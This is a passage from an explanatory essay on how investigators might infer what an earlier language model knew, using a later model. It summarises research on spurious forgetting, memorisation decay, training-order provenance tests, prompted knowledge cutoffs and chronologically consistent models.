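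The gains are a bigger problem for reconstruction than the losses. For OLMo 2 7B, the original model had got wrong at least 26 per cent of the true-or-false questions that the later model got right. These questions concerned events from before the cutoff, so the later model had learned or relearned about them from the newer data. The researchers attribute this mainly to repetition, since only 30 to 40 per cent of the web addresses in the newer data had never appeared in an earlier crawl. So even if B knows that Merz's party won the election in February 2025, A may not have known it in June.

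### How new facts can hide old ones

B may give a wrong answer because it has stopped producing a fact that its weights still store. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) call this spurious forgetting in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*. They trained small models on invented biographies and then on biographies of new people. In some runs, recall of the old facts collapsed, partly recovered even though none of those facts appeared in training again, and then slowly declined.

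To explain this, they built a minimal model that links a key, which stands for a question, to an answer:

kᵢ = √α μ + √(1 − α) eᵢ

p = softmax(W₂ · norm(W₁kᵢ))

Here μ is a direction that all keys share, eᵢ is a direction specific to fact *i*, and α sets how much the keys have in common. W₁ turns the key into an internal state, norm rescales that state to a fixed length, W₂ turns the result into a score for each possible answer, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

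Training on new facts then affects the old ones in two ways:

1. A common shift. Because all keys overlap by about α, each training step moves the internal states of all old facts in nearly the same direction, by about α times the average error on the new facts. If the new answers all come from one part of the vocabulary, the errors agree and the shift grows. If the answers come from the whole vocabulary, the errors largely cancel.
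2. A specific drift. Each old key also overlaps slightly, and at random, with the specific part of each new key. These small movements differ from fact to fact, and nothing in training reverses them.

Suppose the further training contained many reports on newly appointed ministers, and an investigator asks B who Germany's finance minister was in 2023. The right answer is Christian Lindner. Robert Habeck was another minister at the time, and Lars Klingbeil took over the finance ministry in 2025. The scores below are invented.

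| Candidate | Score in A | After a common shift | After a specific drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindner | 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Habeck | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Klingbeil | 2 | 6 | 2 |

The common shift adds 4 to every recent appointee's score, so B answers Klingbeil. Lindner still scores above Habeck, so subtracting 4 from the recent names restores the right answer, Lindner. After the drift, B answers Habeck, and no single correction applied to all facts would restore Lindner.

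The collapse reverses because the internal state has a fixed length. As the common shift grows, it takes up more of that state and leaves less room for what distinguishes one fact from another. This helps at first, because the model is confidently wrong about the new facts. Once the model has learned them individually, the shift interferes with them, so training reduces it and the model recovers the old facts.

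The same pattern appeared in a small Transformer, the type of network that language models use. When its recall was lowest, it recalled only 12 per cent of the affected facts, but for 86 per cent of them it still ranked the right answer first among the answers in the part of the vocabulary used for the old facts.

### What came back in OLMo 2 1B

Palit and colleagues then tested a real language model, OLMo 2 1B, on 422 facts, of which it recalled 87 per cent. They trained it on new facts whose answers did not overlap with the old ones. At each stage of this training, they removed the strongest component of the change in each weight matrix since the start and tested the model again. Removing a random component of the same size made no difference.

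| New facts | Training step | Recall of old facts | Recall with strongest component removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% |

With the invented people, recall of the old facts partly recovered during training, as the minimal model predicts, but with real products it kept declining. This is probably because the kind of product gives a hint about its manufacturer, so the common shift stayed useful and training never removed it. By step 400 the model had lost 32 percentage points of recall. Removing one component restored 24 of them, so about three-quarters of the apparent forgetting was reversible.

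An investigator who has only B can't repeat this, because calculating the change in the weights requires the original weights. Palit and colleagues cite earlier work that restored lost abilities without the original weights, by changing the prompt or training briefly on a few old examples. The investigator could therefore train a copy of B on some of A's logged answers and test it on the rest, as with the tools for undoing edits.

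Months of general training might also leave less earlier knowledge to restore. The answers in general training data come from the whole vocabulary, and in the experiments such data caused slow, steady forgetting with no collapse or recovery. A narrow final stage, such as an update about new governments, is more likely to hide facts that remain in the model.

### Text that never appears again

Those experiments introduced the biographies and products late, after the model had learned the old facts well. *Hubble*, a set of open models by Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), shows what happens to text that a model sees only early in training. The researchers inserted book passages, made-up biographies, test questions and other texts into the training data, some up to 256 times. In one experiment, they trained several one-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each and confined the insertions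 to a different part of the run for each model.

When all the insertions came in the first quarter of training, the final model showed no sign of having memorised them. In checkpoints saved every 2,000 steps, memorisation rose as the copies appeared, peaked after the last one, and then decayed. Insertions in the last quarter left the final model with more memorised text than the same insertions spread over the whole run.

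These tests set only a lower limit on what a model retains. For example, Hubble models could pick a person's random identification number from a list, or complete it after reading the rest of the biography, but could not produce it from the name alone.

Most of what A knew about German politics differs from these insertions because it recurs in later text. The results apply better to a detail that only a few documents contained, such as a local newspaper's account of Merz's swearing-in. A may have been able to reproduce such a detail even if B can't. But if B can reproduce it, and the document was not in B's later training data, that is fairly good evidence that A had encoded it.

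### The order of training leaves a trace

A model's memory of individual texts fades, but a faint record of the order in which it was trained on them can last for a very long time. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, call this palimpsestic memorization, after manuscripts on which traces of erased writing remain visible. A model tends to assign slightly higher probability to text that came later in its training.

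Potts (2026), in *The archai of palimpsestic memorization*, illustrates the effect with a text that OLMo 2 7B read once. Within about 25 training steps, the model's loss on the text fell from 2.74 to 2.48. It then rose gradually, but was still between 2.50 and 2.55 up to 200 steps after the reading. Earlier researchers looked only for sequences that a model could recite word for word, and found no relation between recitation and training order. Potts thinks they missed the relation because their criterion was so strict.

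To test whether B descends from a particular training run, an investigator takes a sample of documents xᵢ from that run, with the steps tᵢ at which the model read them, and computes:

φ = ρ(log P_B(xᵢ), tᵢ)

P_B(xᵢ) is the probability that B gives to the document, and ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how far two orderings agree. Some texts are easier to predict than others for any model, so a second version of the test compares B with an unrelated reference model R:

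φ = ρ(log[P_B(xᵢ) / P_R(xᵢ)], tᵢ)

If the developer shuffled the data and B is unrelated to the run, φ should be close to zero, with a standard error of about 1/√n for *n* documents. The actual correlations were usually between 0.001 and 0.1. A correlation of 0.01 over 250,000 documents is five standard errors from zero, which would happen by chance less than once in a million tests.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested over 40 models that other people had derived from Pythia and OLMo, looking for traces of the order in which the original models saw their training data. In all but six cases, the probability of so strong a result by chance was at most about one in 100 million. The order of the first pass through the data was still detectable in one OLMo model after it had trained on another 2.3 trillion tokens, with a probability of less than one in 10,000 of such a result by chance. The test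 also revealed a probable mistake in the records of a widely used Pythia model, which seems to have trained on a different version of the data from the one its documentation names.

Another version of the test needs only text that a model wrote. The investigator retrains copies of the model on the last part of its data in a different order, then checks whether the original gives the text a higher probability than the copies do. With 640 tokens from a seven-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, the median probability of getting such a result by chance was about 0.001. If A's developer had kept the ordered data and a late checkpoint, the test could help confirm that a batch of logged answers came from A's training run, though "Olaf Scholz" alone would be far too short.

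B can come from the same training run as A without descending from A. If the developer split the run at step 460,000, with one branch leading to A and the other to B, both models would retain traces of the order in which they saw documents before the split. To show that B's training included A's last 10,000 steps, the investigator would have to test only documents from those steps, and the smaller sample would make the result less certain.

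The test also can't date a single fact. Even with a correlation of 0.1, the later of two documents has the higher probability only about 53 per cent of the time, so comparing one article about Scholz with one about Merz would tell us almost nothing about which one B was trained on last. A high probability for an article's wording also doesn't show that the model believed the article's claims, let alone that it believed them in June 2025.

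### Telling the later model to ignore what it learned

Without A, an investigator might use a stand-in. The easiest method is to tell B that its knowledge ends on a certain date and then ask the question again. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested three models on questions whose answers had changed. One example, much like the chancellor case, sets the cutoff in 2022 and asks who the US president is. The model should answer Biden instead of Trump.

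On direct factual questions, the instruction changed the answer about 82.5 per cent of the time. It succeeded only about 19.2 per cent of the time when the later event affected the answer but was not mentioned in the question. For instance, a model told to answer as if its cutoff were in 2018 should give 2020 as the year of the Tokyo Olympics, but it may give 2021 because its training data covers the pandemic.

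Better prompts help a model answer as if from an earlier date. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.3 70B on 900 historical events that it could date correctly. They set cutoffs up to nine years before each event and asked whether the event had ever occurred, so the right answer was always no. The model answered correctly 72 per cent of the time with a plain instruction, and 89.5 per cent with a prompt that had it first state its cutoff in one sentence and recall relevant facts with their years.

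That test is weak for this purpose because a model that denied every event would score 100 per cent. An investigator also needs B to keep everything A knew, because a prompt that suppresses too much would make A seem more ignorant than it was.

Asking a model to check its answer for later knowledge does not reliably remove that knowledge. In one example from *ExAnte* (2025), a model with a cutoff at the end of 2011 mentioned Facebook's stock market launch of May 2012. After the check, its revised answer still described the launch and added how much money it raised. Leakage rates after such checks ranged from 0.1 to 21 per cent, depending on the model and on whether it did the check in the same conversation.

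Later knowledge can also influence an answer without appearing in it. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 477 forecasting questions and told them to use only what was known before January 2023. Some of the events had happened before the models' real cutoffs and some after. If the instruction had worked, the models should have forecast both groups equally well. The instruction closed only 48 per cent of the gap between the groups, and 33 per cent for politics and geopolitics, the subject area of the chancellor question.

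The first group might have been easier, so Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions about late 2024. They used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, so lower is better. DeepSeek-V3.2, which had trained on text from that period, scored 0.136. GPT-5.1, which had not, scored 0.204, although the two did about equally well on events that neither could have known about. Models trained to reason leaked more than the others, even though almost 99 per cent of their written reasoning contained no reference to later events. So even if B's reasoning never mentioned later events, that would not show that B had answered without using its later knowledge.

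Even if B followed the instruction perfectly, its answer would not show whether A had learned of the change of chancellor by June 2025, which is what the investigator wanted to find out. The answer would depend on the cutoff date the investigator chose. B would answer Scholz with a cutoff of April 2025 and Merz with a cutoff of June 2025.

### Training a new model on old text

The other stand-in is a new model trained only on text written up to the date in question. Researchers in finance build such chronologically consistent models because a model trained on reports of what happened to share prices will appear to predict them. He, Lv and colleagues (2025) introduced two families, ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT, in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) added versions that follow instructions, including one trained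 only on text available up to 1999.

In *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve models with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. Each has 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 100 billion tokens. They selected web pages by the date a crawler saved them, which excludes anything written after the cutoff, although many of the pages are much older.

Instruction training was a less obvious source of leaks, because people or current models usually write the sample answers and can include later knowledge. Yan and colleagues had a current model turn each year's documents into questions and answers, using only words from the source document and a list of words such as "and" or "they". A program rejected any pair that broke this rule. Tests of how well each model predicted text from different periods showed a clear break at its cutoff, as expected.

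These models leak far less than a prompted one, but they are poor substitutes for a commercial assistant. The DatedGPT models for 2013, 2017 and 2024 scored 23 to 24 per cent on MMLU, about the same as guessing. The 2024 model made up an answer when asked about Claude Code, which was released in February 2025. If a model this weak named the wrong chancellor, that would be weak evidence about A, which was much larger and was trained on far more text. DatedGPT's training data also ends before Merz took office, and yearly cutoffs are too coarse for a change that happened a month before A's answer.

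A's developer could build a closer match by training a new model with A's design on text up to A's cutoff. If ten such models all answered "Merz" when the context gave the June date, the text would have been sufficient for a model like A to learn of the change, and the handbook instruction would become a more likely explanation for "Scholz". If none did, missing information would become a more likely explanation. But repeated runs by Nadkarni and colleagues showed that models trained on the same data can learn different facts, so the ten models would show only what A could have known from its training text.
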